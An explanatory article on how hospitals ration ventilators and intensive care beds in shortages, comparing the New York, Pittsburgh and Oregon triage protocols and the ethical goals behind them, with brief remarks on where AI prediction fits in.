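# Human Value Judgment in AI-Assisted Allocation of Scarce Lifesaving Resources

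## How scarce lifesaving treatment is rationed and where AI comes in

Hospitals ration lifesaving treatment when they have too few ventilators, intensive care beds or organs for the patients who need them, and some of those who go without will die. In *Facing Covid-19 in Italy*, an article from the first wave of the pandemic, a physician in northern Italy imagined having one free ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient, and two patients with respiratory failure. One was 65, and the other was 85 and had other illnesses. He would put the 65-year-old on the ventilator.

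Many readers will agree with him, though perhaps for different reasons. The younger patient is more likely to survive and has more years to gain, so a doctor who wants to save lives and one who wants to save years of life would choose the same patient. The same article describes a harder choice between a healthy 55-year-old and a young mother with breast cancer whose prognosis is unknown. Software can help with part of this by estimating each patient's chance of survival and sorting patients by the result, but it cannot determine from hospital records whether years of life ought to count.

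### Triage and crisis standards of care

Triage means sorting patients by priority when staff cannot treat all of them at once, or at all. On an ordinary day, an emergency department treats the sickest patients first but refuses nobody. AI tools that assign urgency levels to arriving patients mostly serve this everyday triage. In a severe shortage, the sickest patients can instead go last. When hospitals in northern Idaho ran short in September 2021, patients with poor odds of surviving went into a new "level black", behind the others, according to RACmonitor's *Crisis Care Standards Activated in 10 Northern Idaho Hospitals*.

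Rationing also differs from withholding a treatment that would not help. *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* (Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues, 2022) points out that before the pandemic many Spanish patients never entered intensive care because their doctors expected no benefit from it. Those patients would have stayed out even if beds had been empty. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a National Academy of Medicine paper, warns of doctors who call treatment futile when they are withholding it because of a shortage.

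Crisis standards of care are rules that replace ordinary medical practice when demand exceeds what a health system can supply. Planners use a scale that runs from conventional to contingency to crisis care. *During a COVID-19 surge, 'crisis standards of care' involve excruciating choices* (Wynia, 2021) explains these stages from inside a Colorado hospital system. Contingency measures include cancelling elective surgery and moving surgical staff to other wards, which doctors hope will harm no one. In a crisis, hospitals knowingly give some patients worse care. Wynia's hospital considered moving people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous surge in blood sugar, from intensive care to ordinary wards because few of them need a ventilator.

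The boundary between contingency and crisis is imprecise. A lack of ventilators immediately counts as a crisis, but a nurse can take on one more patient, and then another, with no obvious point at which the rules should change.

Crisis standards also create a conflict between a doctor's duty to care for the patient in front of them and the duty to steward resources for everyone. The Institute of Medicine describes this conflict in *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009) and proposes separating the two jobs. A triage team of clinicians, often with an ethicist, assigns priority to patients its members are not treating, while the bedside doctor continues to work for the patient.

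### The decisions inside an allocation

"Who gets the ventilator?" sounds like one question, but any answer contains at least nine decisions.

1. Declaring a shortage. Someone must decide that ordinary rules no longer hold. In Idaho a hospital system makes a request, a committee advises and the state health director decides. Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho activates crisis standards of care in three health districts* records a disagreement in January 2022: the committee recommended a statewide activation, and the director limited it to the south.

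2. The pool. Someone must settle which patients compete. People who live on ventilators permanently are the hard case. As the Institute of Medicine recounts, a New York task force kept them out of triage while they stayed in long-term care facilities, whereas the World Health Organization wanted everyone to share the sacrifice.

3. The goal. The aim might be the most lives, the most years of life or an equal chance for each person. In Seattle in 1961 a lay committee chose 10 of its first 17 candidates for a new dialysis programme. Its members weighed church work and "potential of service to society", according to Montefiore's *What the Chaos in Hospitals Is Doing to Doctors* (2020).

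4. The permitted criteria. A fact about a patient can be off limits even if it would serve the goal. The triage formula at Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage left out vaccination against COVID-19, as Anchorage Daily News (2021) reported.

5. The prediction. Clinicians or a model estimate what will happen to each patient. Many plans use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a sum from 0 to 24 for failure in six organ systems, where higher means sicker. John Hick, an emergency physician, cautioned in the National Academies' *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) that researchers designed the score to describe groups, not to predict the fate of one patient.

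6. The ranking rule. A rule turns criteria and predictions into an order. It can rank patients one by one, put them into broad bands or refuse everyone beyond a cut-off.

7. Ties. Broad bands produce many equals. A lottery can separate them, or the order of arrival.

8. Reassessment. This is a scheduled review of a patient already on the scarce resource, and it may end in withdrawal. Wynia's colleagues rehearsed telling families that a ventilator was a 48-hour trial. The interval matters a great deal. The journalist Sheri Fink told the National Academies workshop that patients in the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out to need longer on a ventilator than the standard trial allowed.

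9. Override and appeal. An override is a human decision that departs from a recommendation the person has seen. An appeal lets a patient or family contest the result.

A hospital that doesn't plan for a ventilator shortage still rations ventilators by default, because patients who arrive after they run out go without. Wynia counts this as triage too. The Institute of Medicine thought that both a lottery and first come, first served would lead to more deaths, because some ventilators would go to patients who die anyway while others who could have survived go without. This objection assumes that the goal is to save the most lives.

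### Value judgments and optimization

A value judgment is a choice on which people can disagree even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator, and only one ventilator is available. With it, the first patient has a 50% chance of surviving and would then live 10 more years, while the second has a 40% chance and would live 40 more. On average, treating the first patient saves more lives (0.5 against 0.4), but treating the second saves more years of life (16 against 5). Two doctors can accept these numbers and still choose differently, and a more accurate model would not resolve their disagreement.

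Optimization means computing the rule or ranking that best achieves a stated goal under stated limits. At the National Academies workshop, Fink described how the intensive care unit at Bellevue Hospital in New York expected a power failure during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 that would leave six working outlets for 50 patients. Staff made a priority list by hand. If they had agreed to save as many lives as possible and had known each patient's chance of survival with and without power, they could have subtracted the chance without power from the chance with it and given the outlets to the six patients with the largest differences.

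The benefit of treatment is how much it raises a patient's chance of survival. This differs from prognosis, the chance of surviving with treatment. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 70% without, and another has a 60% chance with and 5% without. The first has the better prognosis, but the second gains 55 percentage points from treatment, compared with 20 for the first. Treating the first yields 0.95 expected survivors between the two of them, while treating the second yields 1.30. If a system's designers intend to save the most lives but it ranks patients by prognosis, it therefore contains an error that can be shown mathematically.

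Many real choices combine factual questions with value judgments. A hospital might, for example, refuse intensive care to anyone whose predicted risk of death exceeds 80%. Analysts can compute how many beds this frees. If the score is calibrated, meaning that predicted rates match actual ones, they can also estimate that almost 20 of every 100 patients refused with a risk just above the cutoff would have lived with treatment. Whether that loss of life is acceptable, and whether a hospital may exclude people by a fixed cutoff at all, are value judgments, which are easy to miss once the cutoff is a number in a protocol. Age limits in northern Italy also combined the two. COVID-19 patients often needed 15 to 20 days of ventilation, so machines stayed occupied, and one hospital lowered its age limit from 80 to 75. Scarcity explains why the limit had to change, but the choice to base it on age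 was a value judgment.

### What people mean by "the algorithm"

Arguments about algorithms in triage often run together a points table, a statistical prediction and an optimized policy.

A points table is a short set of scoring rules that a clinician can apply by hand. *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality* describes a well-known table that scores each patient on four-point scales for saving the most lives, saving the most life-years and giving people an equal opportunity to live through life's stages, then adds up the scores. A higher total means lower priority. Choosing the scales is a value judgment, and so is letting a point on one scale offset a point on another.

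A statistical prediction is an estimate, such as a 30% risk of dying in hospital, that a model derives from the records of earlier patients. It covers only the fifth decision on the list, so two hospitals could use the same model and give patients opposite priorities. For an optimized policy, designers state a goal and limits, and a computer searches for the rule that best meets the goal within those limits. The rule may include when to reassess patients and when to withdraw treatment. It depends on the goal the designers chose, even though its output looks like a decision.

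In 2026 AI mainly supplies predictions. Researchers also use it to compute optimized policies, largely in simulation, and a general-purpose language model will recommend a ranking if asked, often without a stated goal. The points tables of the COVID era needed no AI, but the case for improving on fixed tables is fairly strong where prediction is concerned. *Dialysis resource allocation in critical care* notes the limits of triage based only on physiological scores such as SOFA, and favours changing protocols as outcome data arrive. A model can be updated with such data faster than a committee can rewrite a table.

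### Where officials declared a crisis and where hospitals rationed without one

The United States has the best-documented record of formal declarations. The dates below come from the Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022), except for Idaho's 2021 dates. Those come from the state's own timeline because the Network's table misprints the statewide activation as January.

| Place | Start | Scope | End |
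|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 17 April 2020 | Order to adopt and activate the state plan | Expired after renewals, the last in May 2021 |
| Arizona | 26 June 2020 | Statewide, at each hospital's discretion | None listed |
| New Mexico | 10 December 2020 | Statewide | Underlying order ran for 30 days |
| Idaho | 6 September 2021 | Northern district | 20 December 2021 |
| Idaho | 16 September 2021 | Rest of the state | 22 November 2021 |
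| Alaska | 2 October 2021 | State strategies for scarce resources | None listed |
| New Mexico | 25 October 2021 | Order to hospitals | 17 November 2021 |
| Colorado | 9 November 2021 | Hospital staffing | 17 February 2022 |
| Colorado | 7 January 2022 | Emergency medical services | 17 February 2022 |
| District of Columbia | 11 January 2022 | Permission for health care facilities | 15 February 2022 |
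| Idaho | 24 January 2022 | Three southern districts | 15 February 2022 |

Alaska's activation covered 20 facilities, according to the Alaska Department of Health and Social Services' *Alaska activates the State's Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). Some hospitals acted on their own. Providence in Anchorage moved to crisis standards on 11 September 2021, three weeks before the state did, and Nebraska Medicine and several Delaware systems followed in January 2022. Accounts written before the autumn of 2021, including the National Academy of Medicine paper, name only Arizona and New Mexico and leave out New Hampshire's order.

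Even after their declarations, Arizona and New Mexico left it to hospitals to decide whether to ration ventilators, and apparently none did. But Providence hospital in Anchorage did ration care. Four patients there needed continuous dialysis and only two could have it, the Anchorage Daily News reported; one of the other two died. The triage team also had to decide which patient to intubate, because there were too few intensive care beds.

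Elsewhere, hospitals rationed without any declaration. *Systemising triage* reports that in parts of Italy more than ten people competed for each intensive care bed, and doctors began triage before anyone could draft a protocol. Madrid's hospitals had no national or regional rules in March 2020, so they wrote their own. A committee at one of them, the Alcorcón Foundation University Hospital, met 19 times between 19 March and 14 April and assessed 181 patients. It judged that 58.5% were not candidates for advanced life support at that time, but this figure overstates the refusals because the committee also assessed stable patients in case they got worse. The committee had approved 22 of the 24 patients who received life support. Herreros and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors respected its advice, though they concede that patients and relatives had hardly any part in the decisions.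 France also came under severe strain, but it avoided full saturation and systematic triage by adding beds and moving patients between regions, according to *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*.

New York published ventilator guidelines in 2015 but never activated them. Ethicists at Weill Cornell Medical Center wrote 12 versions of a triage protocol, hoping to match state rules that did not come, and gave 2,500 consultations in eight weeks. New York City's hospitals seem never to have run out of ventilators, although many came close. Oregon does not appear in the Network's table, but OPB (2021) reported that the chief physician of a health system in Bend said, "We are rationing care", and that a man in Roseburg died in an emergency department while waiting for an intensive care bed.

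*Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* attributes leaders' reluctance to activate crisis standards to politics, unclear authority, fear of liability, and the difficulty of defining which shortage was bad enough. A statewide trigger such as "no intensive care beds left" worked badly because one hospital could run out while another still had room. Announcing a crisis also frightens people. Idaho's health department quietly activated crisis standards for the first time on a Monday and told the public on Tuesday (Boone, 2021, *Idaho enacts crisis hospital care standards amid COVID surge*). Legal protection, however, gave leaders a reason to act. One purpose of Alaska's emergency order was to limit the liability of providers who acted in good faith (Alaska Department of Health and Social Services, 2021, *Public Health Emergency Order Addendum*), though an Idaho clinician doubted that crisis standards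 would carry much weight in court.

Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed that clinician and 22 others in California, Texas, Minnesota and Idaho for *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023). They recruited through referrals in places under strain, so the interviews cannot show how common rationing was, but they do provide examples of it. A Minnesota doctor with two patients waiting for one long-term care bed gave it to the patient who was about 50 and sent the 80-year-old to an ordinary ward, without "a ton of thought". Idaho had declared a crisis and the guidelines provided for a triage committee, but one hospital there never convened it. Beds went to whoever came first, or to whoever phoned first when a bed opened.

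## How COVID-era ventilator protocols ranked patients

COVID-era ventilator protocols set written rules for most of the decisions involved in allocating ventilators. New York had published its rules in 2015 for an influenza pandemic. The University of Pittsburgh released a model policy in March 2020, which many US hospitals soon adopted, and rewrote it in 2021. Oregon produced a new triage tool in January 2022. All of these protocols first assess how sick a patient is, but they would not select the same patients for ventilators.

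### How the SOFA score is built

New York's rules and the first Pittsburgh policy both rely on the SOFA score. Clinicians score each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and add the scores. The table follows the version in the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) but simplifies the drug doses.

| Organ system and measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
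| Lungs: oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in | Over 400 | 301–400 | 201–300 | 101–200 | 100 or less |
| Clotting: platelets, thousands per microlitre | Over 150 | 101–150 | 51–100 | 21–50 | 20 or less |
| Liver: bilirubin, mg/dL | Under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12 or more |
| Circulation: blood pressure and the drugs that support it | Not low | Low | Low-dose dopamine | More dopamine, or low-dose epinephrine or norepinephrine | Higher doses |
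| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale, 3 to 15 | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | Under 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine, mg/dL | Under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | 5 or more |

A patient would have a SOFA score of 10 with an oxygen ratio of 150 (3 points), a platelet count of 120,000 (1), normal bilirubin (0), a low dose of norepinephrine (3), a Glasgow score of 14 (1) and creatinine of 2.5 (2).

Adding the SOFA points treats a failing kidney as equal to a failing lung. The total also mixes new damage with old. A person on long-term dialysis may ordinarily have creatinine above 5, and so scores 4 points before the acute illness adds any. Disability can have the same effect. The Glasgow scale gives 1 to 5 points for speech, so someone who is fully alert but cannot speak gets 11 out of 15, which adds 2 points to the SOFA score.

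### New York's colour codes

The New York task force wanted to save the most lives, and it counted a life as saved if the patient survived the acute episode, regardless of how long they lived afterward. It rejected first come, first served and priority for health workers, and it used a lottery only for ties. It also rejected advanced age as a criterion because this would discriminate against older people, whose poorer average health already lowers their priority in any clinical score.

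The attending physician examines the patient and passes the data to a triage officer or committee, who decides without having contact with the patient. The process has three steps.

The first step is to check for exclusion criteria, which are conditions that cause death almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. The list includes certain kinds of cardiac arrest, irreversible low blood pressure that does not respond to treatment, brain injury with no movement in response to pain, and burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less. It ends with "any other conditions" of that kind, which leaves much to the doctor's judgment. If a patient's medical history is unavailable, staff may assume that no exclusion applies.

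In the second step, the triage officer assigns each patient a colour based on their SOFA score. Red patients get ventilators first, and yellow patients get any that are left. Blue patients go without while the shortage lasts, and green patients do not need a ventilator. The third step repeats the assessment after 48 and 120 hours on the ventilator, and every 48 hours after that.

| Colour | First assessment | At 48 hours | At 120 hours |
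|---|---|---|---|
| Red | SOFA 7 or less, or only one organ failing | 11 or less and falling | 7 or less and falling steadily |
| Yellow | 8–11 | 7 or less, unchanged | 7 or less, falling only slightly |
| Blue | Over 11, or an exclusion | Over 11, an exclusion, or 8–11 and unchanged | Over 11, an exclusion, or 7 or less and unchanged |

Patients must improve to keep their priority. Someone who starts with a SOFA score of 6 and stays there is red on arrival, yellow after two days and blue after five. The 120-hour column has no row for scores from 8 to 11. A triage officer would presumably apply the task force's general principle that patients who are sicker and not improving are less likely to keep the ventilator.

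Officers may not compare patients within a colour. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law reasoned that a score of 5 does not reliably mean a lower risk of death than a score of 6, so patients of the same colour enter a lottery each time a ventilator becomes free. By the same reasoning, a 7 is hardly different from an 8, but a 7 is red and an 8 is usually yellow, so a one-point difference that is ignored within a colour can decide a patient's priority at the boundary between colours.

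The lottery has one exception. If adults and children are tied, a child aged 17 or younger goes first, because the task force found a strong public preference for saving children.

A patient loses a ventilator only if another eligible patient is waiting. Blue patients lose theirs first, then yellow ones, again by lottery among patients of the same color. Nobody removes a red patient, even for another red patient. Before a removal, families can appeal only on procedural grounds, such as a decision that ignored a relevant clinical criterion. Reviewers periodically examine all the cases afterwards. New York never activated the rules, so estimates of deaths under them come from simulations, including one in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021).

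### Pittsburgh's first framework

Douglas White, a critical care physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and Bernard Lo, of the Greenwall Foundation, thought that saving the most lives was too narrow a goal, so they added a second, saving the most years of life, in *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020). In their accompanying article, *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* (2020), they appealed to the intuition that a patient who stands to lose 40 years of life should have priority over one whose chronic illness will probably be fatal within a few years. The allocation of donor lungs in the US already depended partly on expected survival after the transplant.

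White and Lo also refused to exclude anyone who would ordinarily qualify for intensive care. Some states and professional societies excluded whole groups, such as people with advanced heart failure or end-stage kidney disease. White and Lo objected that such rules apply a test of long-term prognosis only to patients with certain diseases. Exclusions also work badly when a shortage comes and goes, because a patient could be ineligible one day and eligible a few days later. Giving these patients low priority has the same effect during a shortage and no effect once there are enough beds.

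Each patient gets 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score. A major chronic illness that substantially shortens life, such as moderate Alzheimer's disease, adds 2 points. An illness likely to cause death within a year adds 4. The total runs from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest totals go first. White and Lo call a low total a sign of likely benefit, but strictly it measures prognosis, because nobody estimates how the patient would do without the ventilator.

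Younger patients get priority in ties, on the grounds that they have had the least chance to live through life's stages. People whose work supports acute care also get some priority. The policy suggests using their role to break ties, while the article subtracts points from their scores.

An acute care physician serves as triage officer and applies the table, with a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. They should finish the first assessment within 90 minutes. Patients can appeal an initial decision only by claiming an error in the score or the tie-breaker. Appeals against withdrawing a ventilator can go to an independent committee of at least three people, which decides by majority vote.

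### What Pittsburgh changed in 2021

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) keeps the 8-point scale but changes most of its criteria.

| Criterion | March 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving the hospital stay | SOFA under 6: 1 point; 6–8: 2; 9–11: 3; 12 or more: 4 | Predicted risk of death under 25%: 1 point; 25–49%: 2; 50–75%: 3; over 75%: 4 |
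| Major chronic illness | 2 points | None |
| Death expected within a year | 4 points | 4 points |
| Essential workers | Tie-breaker or deduction | 1 point off |
| Highly disadvantaged neighbourhood | None | 1 point off |
| Ties | Younger patient | Younger patient if the age gap is large, then random choice |

The stated goal also changed, from the greatest good for the greatest number in 2020 to saving lives together with fair access to treatment in 2021.

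The Pittsburgh team dropped long-term survival as a criterion because it would penalise people with life-shortening disabilities and people whose lives are shortened by poverty or poor access to care. A patient expected to live 3 more years now ranks equally with one expected to live 30. After consulting disability-rights experts, the team kept the one-year criterion but removed the list of example conditions because it feared that doctors would treat anyone with a listed diagnosis as dying instead of judging the individual case.

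The team dropped SOFA for a more factual reason. Research had found that it distinguished poorly between COVID-19 patients who survived and those who died, and overestimated the risk of death for Black patients relative to white patients. The team preferred LAPS2, a severity score that appeared more accurate and better calibrated across racial groups, though hospitals could choose another.

The deduction for disadvantage is the most unusual addition. Poor patients and patients of colour tend to arrive with worse severity scores, partly because they have more heart failure and kidney disease, so they would get ventilators less often if patients were ranked by survival alone. Staff enter the patient's home address into an online calculator for the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and housing for a neighbourhood of about 1,500 people. If the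 neighbourhood scores 8 or higher out of 10, staff subtract one point from the patient's score. The team used address rather than race because using race faced major legal and political barriers.

This deduction responds to two complaints. The first is that prediction scores overstate the risk for Black patients. A better model could correct that error, but a deduction based on address corrects it only crudely, since a Black patient from a prosperous area gets no deduction. The second complaint is that unjust conditions made some patients sicker in the first place. Even a perfectly accurate model would rank those patients lower, so whether to compensate them is a value judgment.

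The size of the deduction is also a value judgment. One point equals one band of risk, or about 25 percentage points. The University of Pittsburgh gives the range of totals as 1 to 8, but a bus driver from a deprived area with a low risk of death would score −1. If hospitals treat 1 as the minimum, the deductions don't help the patients with the best prognosis.

The 4 points for a terminal illness affect a patient's rank far more. A terminally ill patient with a 10% risk of dying in hospital gets 5 points, while a patient with an 80% risk and no terminal illness gets 4 and goes first, because lower scores get priority. Both versions of the framework produce this ranking, even though both begin with the aim of saving lives.

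### Four patients under three sets of rules

Suppose four adults will each die without a ventilator. Carol lives in a neighbourhood with a deprivation score of 9. The others live in better-off areas, and none of the four is an essential worker. Dan's SOFA score is the one calculated above. The patients and their predicted risks are invented, and SOFA scores cannot be converted into these risks.

| Patient | Age | SOFA | Risk of dying in hospital | Chronic illness | Years left if she or he survives |
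|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | 5 | 20% | Terminal cancer | 0.5 |
| Ben | 35 | 7 | 30% | None | 45 |
| Carol | 68 | 7 | 30% | Moderate Alzheimer's disease | 5 |
| Dan | 45 | 10 | 55% | None | 35 |

The three sets of rules rank them as follows.

| Place | New York 2015 | Pittsburgh 2020 | Pittsburgh 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, Ben and Carol (red, by lottery) | Ben (2 points) | Carol (2 − 1 = 1) |
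| Second | – | Dan (3) | Ben (2) |
| Third | – | Carol (2 + 2 = 4) | Dan (3) |
| Fourth | Dan (yellow) | Ann (1 + 4 = 5) | Ann (1 + 4 = 5) |

Dan, the most likely of the four to die, ranks last in New York but second under the first Pittsburgh policy, which also counts years of life and so places Carol and Ann below him. Ann has the best chance of leaving hospital alive, but both versions of the Pittsburgh policy rank her last because she has only months to live.

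Carol rises from third to first in 2021 because of two changes. Removing the points for Alzheimer's disease lowers her score to 2, which ties her with Ben, but he would win the tie because he is younger. The deduction for her neighbourhood then puts her ahead of him. Neither her neighbourhood nor the difference in age would count in New York, though if Ben were 17, he would get the first ventilator without a lottery.

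With two ventilators, New York's lottery saves 1.47 of these patients on average, the revised Pittsburgh policy 1.40 and the first Pittsburgh policy 1.15. The order reverses for years of life, with the first Pittsburgh policy gaining about 47, the revision 35 and New York 24. Both Pittsburgh versions save fewer lives than the lottery because their designers also valued other things.

The result can also depend on whether a hospital ranks patients by raw total or by group. Pittsburgh lets hospitals use either the raw totals or three colour groups, and the highest-priority group covers totals of 1 to 3. In a hospital that used the groups, Carol, Ben and Dan would all have the highest priority in 2021, and Carol's deduction would make no difference because she would be in that group without it.

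### Oregon's chart

Oregon's *Critical Care Triage Algorithm* (2022) is a one-page flow chart. It gives the order of the steps but no point values, so it cannot rank the four patients by itself.

Staff first ask whether the patient needs and wants critical care and whether there is really a shortage. If there is, they estimate the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay from the degree of organ dysfunction. They then adjust for chronic kidney disease, because a dialysis patient arrives with 4 points. Next they look for reasonable modifications, which are changes to the score that keep a disability from wrongly lowering a patient's priority. They calculate the triage score last, and the patient with the lowest score has the highest priority.

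At this point the chart has a box marked "PAUSE", where staff identify biases and check the scoring. If the score does not fit the clinical picture, they can adjust it with advice from a multidisciplinary triage team. They then confirm the score. The pause lets staff correct a score that misrepresents a patient, but it can also introduce bias by letting them change a score because it feels wrong. The chart's only safeguard against this is a reminder to be mindful of bias.

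A random draw breaks ties, using a blinded tool, presumably so that nobody running it knows which patient is which. Age, occupation and neighbourhood play no part. Patients who are not selected join a waiting list, and staff reassess patients at least every 48 to 72 hours.

This was a considerable change for Oregon, whose rules in spring 2020 had exclusion criteria and broke ties by long-term prognosis (Piscitello, Kapania et al., *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, 2020).

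Oregon lets patients who already have a ventilator keep it as long as they are not getting worse, whereas in New York a patient who has not improved by the fifth day can lose it to someone else. Pittsburgh's policy continues treatment for patients who improve and withdraws it from those who deteriorate substantially, but it has no clear rule for a patient who stays the same. The wording of each protocol's review rules determines how much an existing patient's claim weighs against a newcomer's, which is a value judgment.

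### How much the states differed

Piscitello and colleagues searched for public guidelines from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. By 10 May 2020, they had found detailed guidelines for adults in 26 states. They excluded drafts and documents that did not involve the state health department, so some hospitals in other states may have had rules that were not public.

Of the 26 guidelines, 24 recommended an objective scoring system. Fifteen used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) and three used a modified version, and five also considered chronic illness or reduced life expectancy. Eleven had exclusion criteria, while Colorado, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania advised against them. Six gave certain groups priority from the start. Four states favoured pregnant patients, three favoured health care and other key workers, and Maryland favoured the young. To break ties, six states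 used age first and five allowed first come, first served, which tends to favour people with better access to care.

Twenty-two of the 26 guidelines discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Colorado allowed this only after 14 to 21 days, while New York allowed it after 48 hours. Fifteen of the 26 called for a triage committee, and the other eleven did not name anyone to make the decision. None discussed whether anyone had validated its rules, and none included plans for the state to check how hospitals used them.

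Piscitello and colleagues point out that a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and an illness likely to be fatal within a year would have had high priority in New York but intermediate priority in Pennsylvania. Even states that used the same score divided it differently. According to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a simulation study, a SOFA score of 12 put a patient in New York's lowest priority class, but in the third of four bands in Maryland's 2021 protocol and Colorado's 2020 protocol.

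Some of these differences reflect disagreement about values. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Allocation of Ventilators and Related Scarce Critical Care Resources* (2020) rules out age even as a tie-breaker, and ignores life expectancy unless the patient is dying or has less than six months to live. It allows triage teams to favour patients who will need a ventilator for a much shorter time, since one machine can then serve more people. It uses random choice to assign an available ventilator but, unlike New York's protocol, never to decide who loses one. The group that drafted it could not agree on whether health workers should win ties. Some members thought society owed these workers treatment for the risks they took. An earlier state project had decided against giving them priority because, in a severe shortage, this could systematically deprive other people of ventilators, and because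 it was unclear whether workers who had needed one could return to work soon.

Other differences are harder to defend as value judgments. Pittsburgh and Colorado drew the line for the best prognosis at a SOFA score of 5, while New York and Maryland drew it at 7 or 8, and nobody has a moral reason to prefer one of these numbers. Data on patients' outcomes could show which cutoff best serves a chosen goal, but all four set theirs before they had such data for COVID-19.

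## Choosing the goal of allocation and its moral limits

New York's task force wanted to allocate ventilators to save the most lives, while White and Lo also wanted to consider the years of life saved. No clinical finding could have shown which of them was right. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that no medical criterion is free of values, although doctors sometimes describe allocation as a matter of "medical need".

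### Six goals and two patients

Persad and colleagues, then bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, sort the candidate principles into four families: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. Two invented patients show how widely these families differ.

Only one ventilator is available for two patients. Grace, a 64-year-old intensive care nurse, has a 60% chance of surviving with it and no chance without it. If she survives, she would live about 20 more years. Hugo, a 30-year-old accountant, has a 55% chance of surviving with it and a 5% chance without it. If he survives, he would live about 50 more years.

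| Goal | What decides priority | Grace | Hugo | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | Rise in the chance of survival | 60 points | 50 points | Grace |
| Most life-years | That rise multiplied by the years left | 12 years | 25 years | Hugo |
| Priority to the worst off (the sickest) | Lowest chance of survival without treatment | 0% | 5% | Grace |
| Priority to the young | Fewest years lived so far | 64 | 30 | Hugo |
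| Equal chances | A coin toss | 50% | 50% | Either |
| Reward for essential work | Work that saves others | Nurse | Accountant | Grace |

Better data could change the estimates. If a new model put Grace's chance of survival with the ventilator at 45%, Hugo would come first on lives as well as on life-years, and people who disagree about those two goals would agree on giving him the ventilator. If the model put her chance at 90%, they would still disagree, because she would gain 18 expected years and he would gain 25. Even certainty about outcomes would not settle the choice. If doctors knew that both patients would survive with the ventilator and die without it, the patients would be tied on lives, Hugo would lead on life-years, and Grace would still come first under a rule that favors nurses.

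Patient data can show how often saving the most lives conflicts with saving the most life-years. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* ran several protocols on the records of 3,707 ventilated admissions in the Rochester area of New York, assuming that anyone who went without a ventilator died. With one ventilator for every two patients, ranking by ten-year age bands saved about 29 more lives and about 3,400 more life-years per thousand patients than a lottery, while New York's 2015 rules saved about 13 more lives and 416 more life-years. The two totals rose together because age strongly predicted survival, with 93% of ventilated patients under 25 leaving hospital alive, compared with 50% of the oldest. In a similar population, planners with either goal could support the same rule, though that would not resolve objections to ranking people by age.

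Protocols that saved more lives overall also produced more racial inequality in lives saved. Using age bands saved the most extra lives per thousand among Black and Hispanic patients, who were younger on average, and the fewest among white patients, at 4.4 per thousand.

### Arguments for and against each goal

Saving the most lives seems to need the least defence, since it treats every life as valuable and does not compare people's futures. Persad and colleagues test it with a choice between saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would live 10 years each. Saving the 20-year-old would mean two fewer lives saved but twice as many life-years, and they think it is unclear which choice is better.

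*Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (Kuylen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) draws on discussions with Londoners to develop a defence of counting only lives saved. A life is either saved or not, whereas years come in amounts. If saving any life has value in itself, whatever its length, then extra years add nothing to that value. The paper also argues that life expectancy is linked to age almost by definition, while the chance of survival is linked to age only for certain diseases. But taken strictly, counting only lives makes a rescue that gains four months as good as one that gains 40 years, which few people believe. Most protocols that claim to ignore life expectancy avoid that result by giving low priority to patients expected to die within six months or a year.

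The problem with maximising life-years is that each year counts the same whether the person receiving it has already lived 20 years or 80. Some health systems also discount years lived in poor health. On the British scale that Persad and colleagues describe, ten years with moderately impaired mobility equal eight and a half healthy ones, although someone accustomed to using a wheelchair may value each year as much as anyone else.

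"The worst off" can mean the sickest or the youngest. Emergency departments treat the sickest first, which makes sense when staff can get to the others later. In a lasting shortage, the others may never be treated. Giving a liver to the patient who is dying today can condemn another whose liver disease is progressing and who will be just as ill next year. Persad and colleagues therefore argue that how sick someone is at the moment of choice is morally arbitrary, and they reject the sickest-first principle outright.

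They accept priority for the young for the same reason as White and Lo, because people who die young have had the least life. Unlike a preference by race or sex, this priority applies to each person in turn, since every 65-year-old was once 25. But applied strictly, it would send most resources to infants, and they think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a two-month-old, because she has plans under way and other people have invested in her. Their own proposal, the "complete lives system", gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. This fits their view about the 20-year-old but partly departs from the principle of favoring those who have had the least life, since the infant has had less.

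The forward-looking argument for giving essential workers priority is that saving a nurse also saves her future patients, though Minnesota's planners noted that a nurse who has needed a ventilator may not return to work soon. The backward-looking argument is reciprocity: she took a risk for others, so they owe her something. The University of Pittsburgh's revised policy relies on reciprocity, which is why it extends the priority to grocery clerks and bus drivers. The danger is that decision-makers start to treat respectability as usefulness. Seattle's dialysis committee favoured parents and churchgoers in the 1960s, and critics objected that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have stood little chance of treatment there.

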